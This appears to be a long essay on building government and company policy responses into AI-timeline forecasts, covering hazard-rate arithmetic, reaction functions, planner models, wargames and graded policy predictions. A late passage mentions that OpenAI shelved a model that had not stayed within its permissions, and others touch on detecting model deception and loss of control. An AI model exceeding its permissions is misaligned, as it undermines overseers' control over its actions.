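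Economists met a similar difficulty when they began to model governments. If a model already predicts what a government will do, advising that government seems pointless. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati (1997), in *Will Free Trade with Political Science Put Normative Economists Out of Work?*, call this the "determinacy paradox". They answer that people can't predict their own decisions before making them, so everyone should treat their own choices as exogenous, even if an outside observer could predict them.

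Their answer suggests that readers of AI forecasts should hold their own choices fixed and predict what everyone else will do. This rule gives different people different forecasts, and few people need one that assumes nobody will slow AI down.

A legislator voting on a cap controls only her own vote, which at most decides whether the bill passes. She needs one forecast in which it passes and another in which it fails. Both should include her best guesses about a possible presidential veto, how companies will react and what China will do. If she assumes nobody else will act when the bill fails, she will overestimate what passing it would achieve.

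She can also use the date that assumes no slowdown at all to work out how soon a rule would have to work. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog estimated that an enforceable American rule would take four to six years from the start of the process, while the group's model put the Automated Coder in June 2028. If the process began in December 2026, the rule would arrive two and a half to four and a half years too late. The reader's estimate may be too pessimistic, since the EU's duties for general-purpose models began 32 months after ChatGPT appeared, but even 32 months would be too long. An all-things-considered date could mislead her into thinking she has time to spare, when the forecaster might expect AI in 2031 only because he expects Congress to pass her bill.

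A laboratory can treat its own restraint as fixed, but it has to predict what its rivals and the government will do. In January 2027 Anthropic has to decide whether to start training its next model or extend the delay. For each option, it would want to know when Google and OpenAI are likely to reach the same level, allowing for any pauses of their own. Before buying chips, it needs to estimate the chance that a cap would leave them idle. Its security staff should plan for something close to the earliest date that is technically possible, because being ready a year early does much less harm than being ready a year late.

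Most investors have no influence on AI policy, so they need the all-things-considered forecast. Suppose an investment pays off only if the milestone arrives within four years. In the two-worlds example, the chance of that is 20%, and an investor who mistook the fixed-policy 50% for a prediction might pay two and a half times what the investment is worth. Her mistake would be about the fast world, where she expects the biggest profits and governments are most likely to step in. She also has to consider laws on the use of AI, which can reduce a company's revenue without delaying any model.

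A small country such as Estonia has little influence over American and Chinese policy, so its government should predict that policy and hold fixed only its own choices, such as when to retrain civil servants or whether to let AI make medical decisions. The UK Government Office for Science did nearly this when it left only British intervention out of its scenarios. But a country's influence matters more than its population. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines are essential for making the most advanced chips, so the Dutch government can't treat the pace of AI as entirely outside its control.

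Safety researchers have a harder choice. A researcher may decide to prepare for the case in which nobody slows AI down, since that is when governments will help her work least. She is assuming that no slowdown will come, not preventing one, so in the two-worlds example she should give the fast world a 31% chance. If she used 50%, she would put too much effort into projects that have to finish within three years. A colleague studying what would happen if a law forbade states to slow AI down should use 50%.

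Predictions about policy can also change which problems a researcher works on. In a 2023 essay, Matthew Barnett gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. He urged people worried about AI to focus on designing regulation well and on problems that society wouldn't solve by default. If he is right, a researcher who assumes that governments will do nothing may spend years on work that regulators would have required companies to do anyway. But many rules may restrict how businesses use AI without delaying when a company first has a dangerous model internally. A researcher worried about that model should expect extra time only from policies that slow its development.

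## How can a policy response be built into a forecast?

An investor needs a forecast that includes the policy response, and a legislator needs one that includes everyone's response except her own. Both forecasts require working out how AI progress will affect policy and how policy will then affect progress. A forecaster can do this with a few lines of arithmetic, a simulation, an economic model, a set of forecasting questions or a game.

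### A yearly chance of slowdown

The least demanding method adds one random event to a trend line. The forecaster picks a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that a slowdown begins if it hasn't begun already. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies hazard rates to a different event, an irreversible loss of human control over AI, but the arithmetic is the same. Hazards add up over time. If they add up to *H*, the chance that the event has happened is

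1 − e^(−*H*).

At 0.01 a month, *H* reaches 0.12 after a year, and the chance is about 11%.

Suppose capability grows by 1 unit a year from zero, and a milestone lies at 4 units. Nobody is alarmed until capability reaches 2 units. From then on, a slowdown has a hazard rate of 0.25 a year, and if one happens, it permanently cuts growth to a quarter of a unit a year.

Without a slowdown, the milestone arrives after 4 years. AI spends two of those years above 2 units, so *H* is 0.5, and the chance of reaching the milestone with no slowdown is e^(−0.5), or 61%. If a slowdown begins *s* years after capability passes 2 units, another 2 − *s* units remain, and each takes four years. The milestone then arrives after

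2 + *s* + 4 × (2 − *s*) = 10 − 3*s* years.

A slowdown that begins immediately delays the milestone to year 10, while one that begins just before the milestone barely delays it. The 90th percentile corresponds to the time *s* by which a slowdown has a 10% chance of having begun. This is about five months, or 0.42 years, which puts the milestone at 8.7 years.

| Hazard rate per year | Chance of a slowdown before the milestone | Median arrival | Mean arrival | 90th percentile |
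|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4 years | 4 years | 4 years |
| 0.25 | 39% | 4 years | 5.3 years | 8.7 years |
| 0.5 | 63% | 5.8 years | 6.2 years | 9.4 years |

At a hazard rate of 0.25, the policy response adds more than a year to the mean and nearly five years to the 90th percentile, but it does not change the median. The median moves only when a slowdown becomes more likely than not, which in this example takes a hazard rate of about 0.35. In a real forecast, the speed of the technology is also uncertain, so the median would usually start to move at a slightly lower hazard rate. But many of the best-known AI forecasts are medians, and a forecaster who publishes only a median could model a substantial policy response and still report the same date as someone who ignored policy.

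The late dates depend heavily on how long a slowdown lasts. If growth returned to normal after one year, a slowdown would reduce progress by at most three-quarters of a unit, a delay of nine months. The 90th percentile would then fall from 8.7 years to 4.75. Doubling the hazard rate instead would only raise it from 8.7 to 9.4. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic were for weeks, so a forecaster who assumes permanent slowdowns needs a reason to expect something so different.

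She also has to decide whether the hazard builds up with time or with progress. In this example it builds up with time, so if capability grew twice as fast, AI would go from 2 units to 4 in one year and *H* would be only 0.25. The chance of a slowdown before the milestone would fall from 39% to 22%, because governments would have less time to act. If the hazard were instead 0.25 for each unit of capability, the chance would be 39% at any speed. Faster progress makes a slowdown more likely, as in the two-worlds example, only if the yearly hazard rises more than proportionally with speed.

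Gan makes the same distinction for catastrophes. *State hazard* builds up for as long as a dangerous model exists, and *step hazard* builds up with each advance to a stronger one. A slowdown that depends on Congress finding time for a bill resembles state hazard, while one triggered by an alarming new model resembles step hazard. Choosing one over the other can reverse the effect of faster progress on the forecast, but forecasters can easily make this choice without noticing, because "25% a year" sounds like a neutral assumption.

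The method's main weakness is that the forecaster has to supply the rate. The United States has never capped training by its own companies, so she can't estimate the rate by counting past cases and dividing by the years. She has to make a guess about politics, and converting that guess into dates doesn't make it more accurate.

### A rule for how policy reacts

With a single hazard rate, policy changes once, at a random moment. A *reaction function* is a rule in a model that sets policy according to capability, harm or public concern, so policy can tighten a little with every advance. Some epidemic and climate models use such rules to represent how people or governments respond.

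In the same example, suppose that once capability *C* passes 2 units, governments hold its growth to

1 / (1 + 0.64 × (*C* − 2))

units a year. Growth falls to 61% of its old speed at 3 units and 44% at 4. The milestone arrives after 5.3 years, the same as the mean at a hazard rate of 0.25, because the 0.64 was set to make them match. But the two methods describe very different futures. The reaction function gives 5.3 years for certain. With the hazard rate, the milestone most likely arrives after exactly 4 years, and the chance that it arrives within four months of the 5.3-year mark is only about 4%. A smooth rule is therefore a poor description of politics if governments tend to do nothing for years and then act suddenly.

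A reaction function makes the effect of a policy lag easy to see. If governments respond to the capability AI had a year earlier, AI advances from 2 units of capability to 3 before anyone limits it, and it reaches the milestone after about 4.4 years. The one-year lag cuts the delay from policy from 15 months to 5, although governments follow the same rule.

Gan studies a stricter rule, based on the AI Futures Project's proposal to limit risk directly. A regulator caps the monthly hazard of catastrophe. When the company would exceed the cap, it slows down just enough to stay under it and moves the freed computing power into safety research. The findings lower the hazard of every later model.

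The scenario runs from the Automated Coder to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which takes 18 months at full speed. The regulator promises to keep danger under a cap, but without new safety knowledge the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows. Safety research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times, which would take at least 17.2 months even with all the company's computing power. The regulator also promises to add no more than 12 months of delay, for a total of 30 months, so that a rival can't catch up. It can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% (17.2/30) as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

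In this model, policy tightens and loosens in response to AI, but the rule it follows is an outside assumption. Gan works out what would happen if a regulator committed to the cap, but doesn't estimate the chance that any regulator will. A forecaster who used the rule would still have to estimate that chance, and the chance that the next government would keep the rule.

### Many reactions at once

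*System dynamics* combines many such rules in one simulation. The modeller draws a diagram of stocks, such as computing power or public anger, and the flows that raise or lower them. A computer then simulates the system in small time steps and plots the results. In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small groups research AI risk, built such a model to study rules that limit AI capability.

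Their model has three layers. The bottom layer covers the technology and the market. It feeds into the middle layer, which covers how people perceive present and future harms. That feeds into the top layer, political responses, where activism, public concern and industry influence shape national and international rules. The top layer then feeds back into the bottom one.

Within these layers, more capable AI speeds up AI research and attracts investment, which makes AI more capable still. It also gives safety researchers better tools and more advanced models to study, but the same advances make any AI that doesn't act as intended more powerful. As AI causes harm and becomes harder to control, public anger grows and leads to regulation that limits capability. Activists speed up this response to harm, while companies with money at stake obstruct it. The team's political layer also has a reinforcing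 loop, in which a growing industry can afford more lobbying, which lets it keep growing.

The team began with these causal stories in plain English. Some members checked them against published research while others drew them as maps, and they added equations only once the maps made sense. Every quantity in the model runs from 0 to 1. A capability of 1 means full artificial general intelligence, and many of the model's assumptions no longer hold at that point. The model uses a smooth "incident rate" in place of separate accidents, so it can't represent a single shocking event that suddenly changes politics. This is a serious omission, because such events may matter a great deal to AI policy.

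The team also made a much smaller model, with only a capacity that grows and a limit that chases it. Capacity here can stand for AI capability and the limit for society's controls on it. Let *C* be the capacity, *L* the limit and *G* = *C* − *L* the gap between them. Capacity grows at a rate *a* times the gap, and the limit grows at a rate *k* times the gap:

d*C*/d*t* = *aG*

d*L*/d*t* = *kG*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

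d*G*/d*t* = (*a* − *k*)*G*, so *G*(*t*) = *G*₀ × e^((*a* − *k*)*t*),

where *G*₀ is the gap at the start. If *k* is greater than *a*, the gap shrinks towards zero, and capacity levels off at *aG*₀/(*k* − *a*) above its starting point. If the two are equal, the gap never changes, and capacity grows in a straight line. If *k* is smaller than *a*, the gap and the capacity both grow exponentially. The starting gap affects how high the curve goes but not which of these shapes it has.

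The result implies that damping feedback, in which alarm leads to regulation, can stop a process that feeds on itself only if the regulatory limit grows faster, for a given gap, than the process does.

Early data would do little to show which case applies. With *a* at 0.5 a year and a starting gap of 1 unit, capacity eventually stops 5 units above its starting point if *k* is 0.6, but grows without end if *k* is 0.4. After one year, it has risen by 0.48 units in the first case and 0.53 in the second, a difference that ordinary errors in AI benchmarks could easily hide. The model also has no lag, and while the gap is open, its limit can only rise. Real limits can fall, as American reporting rules did when Trump revoked Biden's order.

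The team did not do a sensitivity analysis on the larger model, which would have varied its settings systematically to see which results survive. They cited limited time and tools and left this for future work. They also value the model's structure more than its output. When a curve looked implausible, they took it as a sign that some of the logic was wrong and revised it. This is a reasonable way to find gaps in one's own thinking, and the team reports that writing assumptions precisely enough to calculate with exposed many they hadn't noticed. But because the team adjusted the model until the curves looked plausible, a forecaster can't cite their plausibility as evidence for the model.

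It may be most useful to forecasters as a checklist. Each step from a new capability to a rule delays and weakens the response, so the team looked for steps that could strengthen it, such as the public overreacting to an incident or a politician going further than voters ask. They also suggest that a mild transparency law could matter more than it seems to, if it lets governments respond faster to the next incident. A forecaster who assumes that only caps affect the pace of AI would miss this effect.

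### What an ideal planner would do

Economists often work out the best policy instead of predicting what governments will do. They assume a single benevolent planner, as Epoch AI did in GATE. Some economists' models include a danger that can give the planner a reason to hold AI back.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that grows faster than the old one but might turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back. In outline, the planner adopts it in a sector only if

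extra output now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss.

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive if so, and *η* is the chance that the sector would be stuck with the technology. The loss includes all the future damage and the old technology's lost output. Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, so the planner adopts the technology in a few sectors at first and spreads it faster as *μ* falls.

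When the potential damage is large, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, except perhaps in the early years. The damage grows with the technology's power, and if the long-run benefits are huge, a short delay gives up relatively little of them. This is damping feedback, but it comes from a planner's calculation rather than public alarm. Companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology faster than the planner would.

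In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger just by waiting, no matter how few sectors use the technology. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* presents the economist Joshua Gans's view that the case for a pause depends on whether people can learn about harms during it. If they can't, he thinks there is little choice but to push forward, unless people are really worried. The disagreement matters for AI because researchers may need access to strong models to find out how dangerous they are, as Amodei argued about the calls for a pause in 2023.

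Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers human extinction. AI makes consumption grow at a rate *g*, but each year of using it carries a probability *δ* of ending humanity. If some use of AI is worthwhile, the planner should continue until

*v*(*c*) = *g*/*δ*,

where *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, for someone who consumes *c*. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American today. It rises as people get richer, because another gadget matters less to them and staying alive matters more.

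Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk is then 10, and the planner uses AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on *γ*, which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption rises. With *γ* at 1, the planner uses AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is one in three. With *γ* at 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is already below 6, so the planner stops immediately for either value of *γ*.

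Jones made up these risk figures to illustrate the trade-off, and thinks the real uncertainty surely covers both, so a forecaster who used the model to predict policy would get anything from an immediate halt to 40 years of rapid growth. Even a planner's policy would depend on what AI turns out to be good at. Jones finds that the planner accepts much more risk if AI lengthens people's lives, since longer lives are worth as much to the rich as to the poor.

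Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, let technology keep improving and ask what happens to the risk. The yearly hazard of an existential catastrophe is

*δ* = constant × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*,

where *A* is the level of technology and *x* is the share of possible consumption that the planner allows. Lowering *x* means giving up some consumption for safety. At first, people are too poor for that to be worthwhile, so the hazard rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, the planner gives up a growing share of consumption, and the hazard falls. The pair call this rise and fall an *existential risk Kuznets curve*, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

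Long-run survival is possible in this model only if *γ* is greater than 1, so that extra consumption loses its appeal quickly. The model also assumes that *β* is greater than *α*, so spending all the gains from new technology on safety would reduce the hazard. In an illustrative simulation, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in around 25 years. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises it by about 0.7 percentage points because humanity spends less time in the dangerous period. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high.

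None of these results predicts what governments will do, because the planner faces no elections, lobbyists or rival countries. A planner of this kind would not have switched policy overnight, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, because neither the technology nor its dangers had changed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for faster growth also depends partly on good policy, and they accept that acceleration could increase risk if policy failed badly enough.

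Acemoglu and Lensman provide both the planner's path and the path of unregulated companies, but real policy can fall outside the range between them. A government that fears losing a race may subsidise AI and advance it faster than companies would alone, while one frightened of AI may ban uses that the planner would allow.

Two of the models also include only the effect of progress on policy, not the reverse. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model and in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, the planner decides how to use the technology, but the technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the planner does. Either model could help someone estimate when AI will spread through the economy, but not how much a policy response would delay a milestone in the laboratory.

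### One question for each arrow

Forecasters can also ask people separately how AI progress affects policy and how policy affects AI progress, instead of writing equations for politics. In 2023 Metaculus tried this in a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, the group behind that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause. About 20 professional forecasters and experts in AI and AI policy took part.

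The organisers first wrote four scenarios for 2030, which differed in how suddenly AI advanced and how far companies and countries cooperated. With the experts' help, they listed developments that could lead towards each scenario, and then policies that might affect those developments. In most of the resulting questions, participants estimated either the chance of a policy with and without some earlier event, such as an AI disaster, or the chance of an outcome, such as recursive self-improvement, with and without the policy. They thought limits on training were three times as likely if a moderate AI catastrophe came first.

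With invented numbers, suppose a serious AI incident has a 40% chance of happening by 2028. Forecasters give a cap on training a 30% chance after an incident and a 5% chance otherwise. They give a milestone a 30% chance of arriving by 2031 with a cap and 60% without one. The overall chance of a cap is

0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%,

and the chance of the milestone is

0.15 × 30% + 0.85 × 60% = 55.5%.

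The result is an all-things-considered forecast whose parts readers can replace separately.

The chain becomes misleading when a forecaster tries to update it. Suppose the incident happens. The chance of a cap rises to 30%, so the chain puts the milestone at 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 51%, slightly lower than before. But a serious incident is also evidence that AI is advancing quickly. If the organisers had asked about each combination of incident and cap, the same forecasters might have answered like this:

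| | Chance of this combination | Chance of the milestone by 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident and cap | 12% | 33% |
| Incident, no cap | 28% | 80% |
| No incident, cap | 3% | 18% |
| No incident, no cap | 57% | 50% |

Averaged over incidents, these answers still give 30% with a cap, 60% without, and about 55% overall, which matches the earlier answers to within rounding. But after an incident, the chance of the milestone is 0.3 × 33% + 0.7 × 80%, or 66%. An incident therefore raises the forecast in the full table, whereas it lowers it in the short chain. The short chain is wrong because in it, an incident affects the milestone only by causing a cap.

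Asking about every combination of events solves this but quickly becomes impractical. Five yes-or-no events have 32 combinations, and few people have considered opinions about most of them. Even in Metaculus's workshop, each question drew only five or six forecasts on average, and the organisers warned against treating the numbers as authoritative. Many conditional questions also can't be scored, because their condition never comes true.

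One advantage of linked questions over the models described above is that the people answering can use anything they know, including who chairs a committee and which senators are retiring, without having to express it as a rate. This also makes their answers hard to check, since two people may both answer 30% for incompatible reasons.

### Playing it out

In a role-playing game, people play governments and companies and respond to AI progress as it happens. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* between September 2020 and July 2024 and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Most games had 8 to 12 players, in teams for the United States, China and technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

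Each turn covers two years. The teams write down their moves without seeing what the others have chosen, and may keep some moves secret. A team can take only two policy actions a turn so, like real legislators, it can't attend to everything. Teams also decide how to spend their research effort, which moves AI through a series of levels towards *radically transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A facilitator decides the outcomes, sometimes by rolling dice.

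Governments in the games were usually slow and mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some government players were still working on misinformation while companies pursued the most powerful AI in the game. A strong early safety policy sometimes led to complacency, and governments turned to other subjects in later turns. An American election that changed the party in power often broke up earlier agreements. Players agreed to slow AI down or develop it jointly in only a few games, and defections from those agreements were common. Interrupting the supply of chips slowed AI but didn't stop it.

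In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to deploy radically transformative AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns. No team ever chose to wait, although many players knew the risks well and had spent the game warning governments about them.

The 43 games don't give a reliable probability that companies will hold back. If they were independent trials, a run with no delays would suggest that companies hold back less than about 7% of the time. But only three facilitators ran the games, and they had helped design the game and compared notes as they went. They also wrote the paper, partly from memory, because they had filled in the record form for only 17 of the games. Most groups included people who worked in AI or were training to, unlike real cabinets.

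Some of the findings also follow from the game's rules. The designers set up the game so that companies would race ahead and create problems unless governments acted early. When governments fall behind in the game, this shows that players rarely overcame that disadvantage, but it isn't separate evidence that real governments will fall behind. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators may also have pushed the stories in particular directions.

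The game also ends, and players who want to win before then have little reason to wait. Real companies expect to be in business the following year and have customers, employees and reputations to lose. In 2026 OpenAI shelved a model that hadn't stayed within its permissions, and Anthropic delayed training its next model. These cases make it risky to assume that companies will never hold back. They don't refute the finding, though, because neither company was about to deploy anything as powerful as the AI at the end of the game, where the pressure to go first would be far greater.

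Games are better at revealing responses that a modeller wouldn't have thought to include. In quite a few of the 43 games, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI, sometimes with military force. Such an attack is a policy response to AI progress and could delay a milestone by years, but a model in which governments can only pass laws or fund research leaves it out. A forecaster who learns of this response from a game can add it to her hazard rate or write a conditional question about it, but she still has to estimate its probability from another source.

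## How well can the policy response be predicted?

Any forecast that includes policy has to estimate what governments and companies will do, and if those estimates are poor enough, they could make the forecast worse. There are good reasons to expect large errors, and some of the dated predictions people have made about AI policy since 2023 can now be checked against events.

### Why large errors are likely

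Governments have rarely faced anything like advanced AI, so forecasters have to rely on loosely similar past cases, and the forecast can depend largely on which cases they choose. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop on whether the US government would lead the project that builds the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold. The organisers sorted 35 past American innovations into five groups and counted how many came from government-led projects. The share was 23% for earlier AI developments, 40% for technologies that many industries use, and 78% for extremely expensive projects. Advanced AI could reasonably belong in all three of these groups.

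A forecaster can be sure that governments will respond to AI and still not know whether they will slow it down or speed it up. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, more than 70% of experts thought a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent, while 53% thought a conflict between the United States and China would fragment it. The council adds that open conflict would probably accelerate AI development. One government can also do both, speeding AI up with some policies and slowing it down with others. In January 2026, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, a senior White House official summed up the administration's plan as removing barriers, securing energy and exporting American technology. Five months later the administration cut off foreigners' access to two of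 Anthropic's models.

Small differences in support can decide whether there is a policy at all. To override a veto by President Trump in the new Senate, the Democrats would need 11 Republican votes. If a forecaster expects nine, with a standard deviation of three, the chance of success in the Senate is about 31%. If she expects twelve, it is about 69%. Hardly anyone could predict whether nine or twelve senators would defy a president of their own party over an unfinished bill.

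A newly elected government can reverse a measure soon after it begins. In Metaculus' *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024), forecasters gave an 89% chance that someone would revoke or substantially amend President Biden's AI order before November 2028. Trump revoked it in January 2025. The revocation led Metaculus (2024) to annul another question that day, on whether the government would find that a model had passed 10²⁶ operations, the order's reporting threshold. Forecasters had given that a 90% chance, and their forecasts can no longer be scored.

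When an AI company holds back a model before governments act, forecasters disagree about whether government restrictions will come sooner or later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Some panelists expected this early because Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous abilities had arrived. Others expected it late because they thought such voluntary restraint takes the place of government action.

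There is also no agreed measure of how strict a policy is, so each forecasting site decides what counts. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, a crowd forecast for 2025, counted only acts of Congress with binding requirements. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, a similar question about 2026, also counts executive orders. Biden's order would not have met RAND's criteria but might have met Manifold's. Comparing the two sites' probabilities therefore isn't enough to tell whether American policy is getting stricter.

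### The 2023 workshop, graded

The 2023 workshop held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute is one of the best early tests, because participants assigned probabilities and dates to specific policies. Each probability is the median of, on average, five or six answers.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on computing power by 2025, after a moderate AI catastrophe | 30% | No limits, and unclear whether a catastrophe came first |
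| The same limits without a catastrophe | 10% | No limits |
| Required reporting of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Required from late 2023, revoked in January 2025 |
| Joint statement by three of the largest AI companies to constrain development or deployment, before 2027 | 50% | Not on a strict reading |

The limits on computing power never came. Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?* resolved No, but it was about how much computing hardware a company may own, according to Manifold's *Will the US place restrictions on the total compute capacity*, while the workshop's report described a limit on training runs. Manifold's *Will the US government commit to legal restrictions on large AI training* covered training runs up to the start of 2025 and also resolved No.

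It is harder to say which of the two probabilities to grade. The participants gave a moderate catastrophe an 80% chance by 2030. Metaculus defined this as a disaster, or a series of disasters within 30 days, that led a senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. The definition set no minimum for deaths or damage, so a wave of AI-assisted fraud might have qualified if one such official had publicly expressed concern about it.

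The probabilities also fit together only barely. The participants gave limits on computing power a 15% chance by 2027. If the chance by 2025 was 10% without a catastrophe and 30% after one, then a catastrophe could have had at most a 25% chance by 2025, since

0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 30% = 15%.

That maximum leaves no probability for limits that arrive between 2025 and 2027. Medians from such small groups can easily be this uneven.

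How well the participants forecast the reporting requirement depends on what "by 2026" means. If it means at any time before 2026, they gave only a 15% chance to something that Biden's order did within months of the workshop. If it means that the rule had to be in force when 2026 began, they were right to be doubtful, although they could hardly have foreseen that Biden would create the rule and his successor would cancel it.

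Little time remains for the joint statement. Metaculus also put the question to the public with a deadline one year earlier. Shortly before it closed, the forecast in Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) stood at 0.5%, and Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?* resolved No. Some events in 2026 loosely resembled such a statement. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, but they signed as individuals, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the text doesn't call for a stop or a pause. In September the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord and accepted safety audits. A generous judge might call this a commitment to constrain deployment, since an audit could delay a release, but a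 strict one would object that no company agreed to any limit.

Forecasters who followed the news in the summer of 2026 would have had trouble estimating how likely AI companies were to coordinate on pacing. Early in July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the largest companies had weakened key commitments. Twenty-three days later, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described momentum for a pause or pacing as at a historic tipping point. The sponsors of three state AI laws evidently thought the companies had not yet coordinated by 4 September, when they were still asking them to work together on pacing in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

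These ambiguities are large enough to reverse the overall grade. Forecasts are often graded by *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The workshop's three forecasts average 0.09, which is good, on the most favorable reading of its questions, but 0.35, which is worse than always answering 50%, on the least favorable. The forecast about the joint statement scores 0.25 on either reading, so almost all of the difference comes from what "by 2026" means.

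The participants also gave about a 25% chance that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would publicly come out against AI racing by 2025. In July 2026, Axios quoted him as having discussed the "need" to slow AI. If that counts as coming out against racing, the participants picked a plausible event but would still have lost points for the date. Such timing errors matter to anyone who wants to know whether a milestone will arrive in 2028 or 2030.

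### Later questions

Forecasters have usually been right about American legislation just before the deadline. The RAND crowd's final forecast gave a 1% chance that Congress would pass a law substantively regulating AI before 2026, and Congress passed none. The Metaculus question *Will the US restrict Chinese AI developers' access to US cloud compute* (will_aldred, 2024), which had a deadline at the end of 2024, also stood at 1% when it resolved No. Accuracy this late is weak evidence of skill, because by the last weeks almost anyone can see that a bill won't pass.

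Earlier forecasts did less well. Manifold's *Will the US implement a policy for rapid shutdown of large compute* lists prices from about September 2024, including a 45% chance of the same limit on Chinese cloud access, a 27% chance that the United States would pass a law before 2026 that substantially slowed AI, and a 5% chance of legal restrictions on large training runs by January 2025. None happened. But if all three prices were right and the events were independent, the chance of none happening would have been 38% (0.55 × 0.73 × 0.95), so this is weak evidence that traders overestimated the chances.

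Forecasts also changed a lot within the year. In May 2025, the crowd in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* put the chance of new or broader American export controls on AI technology that year at 55%. By December, the estimate had fallen to 10%. A forecaster who had used the May figure in a model of Chinese AI progress would have had to revise the model before the year ended, even if the technology had not changed.

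Forecasters correctly considered a company pause unlikely before 2026, but their low probabilities soon became a poor guide to company restraint. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) asked about a safety pause in all training runs above a certain size before 2026. Forecasters gave this a probability of 2.5% at one point and 0.1% near the end. OpenAI announced its first training pause less than eight months after the deadline, though the pause covered only part of the company's training.

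The Forecasting Research Institute's panel was nearly surprised in a similar way. The median expert gave a 25% chance that by 2028 a major government would restrict the first public release of an AI system, and a 50% chance that one would by 2030. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. This didn't count under the institute's rules because Anthropic had already released both models, but that distinction would probably matter less to a company planning its next release than to the person scoring the question.

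### *AI 2027* and its politics

*AI 2027* predicted technology better than politics, according to its August 2026 self-assessment. By that assessment, AI was advancing at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed, and the section on early 2026, about the automation of coding, had held up well. So had the guess that China would be about six months behind.

Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The survey they used to measure this showed no increase, but they believed that people were paying much more attention to AI than a year before, and wondered whether they had chosen the wrong measure. In the scenario, the Chinese government also merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a high priority by mid-2026. The authors say they aren't experts on China, but they thought they would have heard by August if this had happened.

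Some of this may be a mistake about timing rather than politics. If the world runs at 75% of the scenario's speed, events the scenario placed 14 or 15 months after publication should take 19 or 20 months, which means November or December 2026. The exit poll in which a majority of voters called AI and data centres a major factor came that November. A forecaster who ties political events to levels of AI capability will get their dates wrong whenever she gets the pace of the technology wrong, even if she understands politics perfectly.

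The authors' technical predictions also had errors. They overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research when the scenario began, and expected AI companies to have better security by mid-2026. They also graded their own predictions, which makes the comparison between their technical and political predictions less reliable.

### A government-led project

At the three-hour online workshop on a government-led project, six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy assumed that the first AI able to speed up AI research tenfold would appear in the United States by the end of 2035. They then estimated the chance that the government would both decide when that AI's training starts and stops and acquire the finished model.

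On average, participants said 34%, with a 90% interval from 11% to 61%. The interval is the range in which each participant thought an ideal forecaster's answer would fall. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Metaculus had 13% for a roughly similar question, and the organisers' tool gave 59% when all five groups of past innovations were treated as equally relevant. Nobody can check the 34% yet, but the spread from 13% to 59% among reasonable methods suggests that a precise forecast isn't possible at present.

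After the participants had discussed the question and seen each other's reasons and the historical data, their final answers still closely matched their first ones (R² = 0.9). Some thought that competition with China would force the government to act. Others expected AI to advance too quickly, and with too few attention-grabbing signs, for the government to start a project in time. The two groups disagreed about whether rapid progress makes a policy response more likely.

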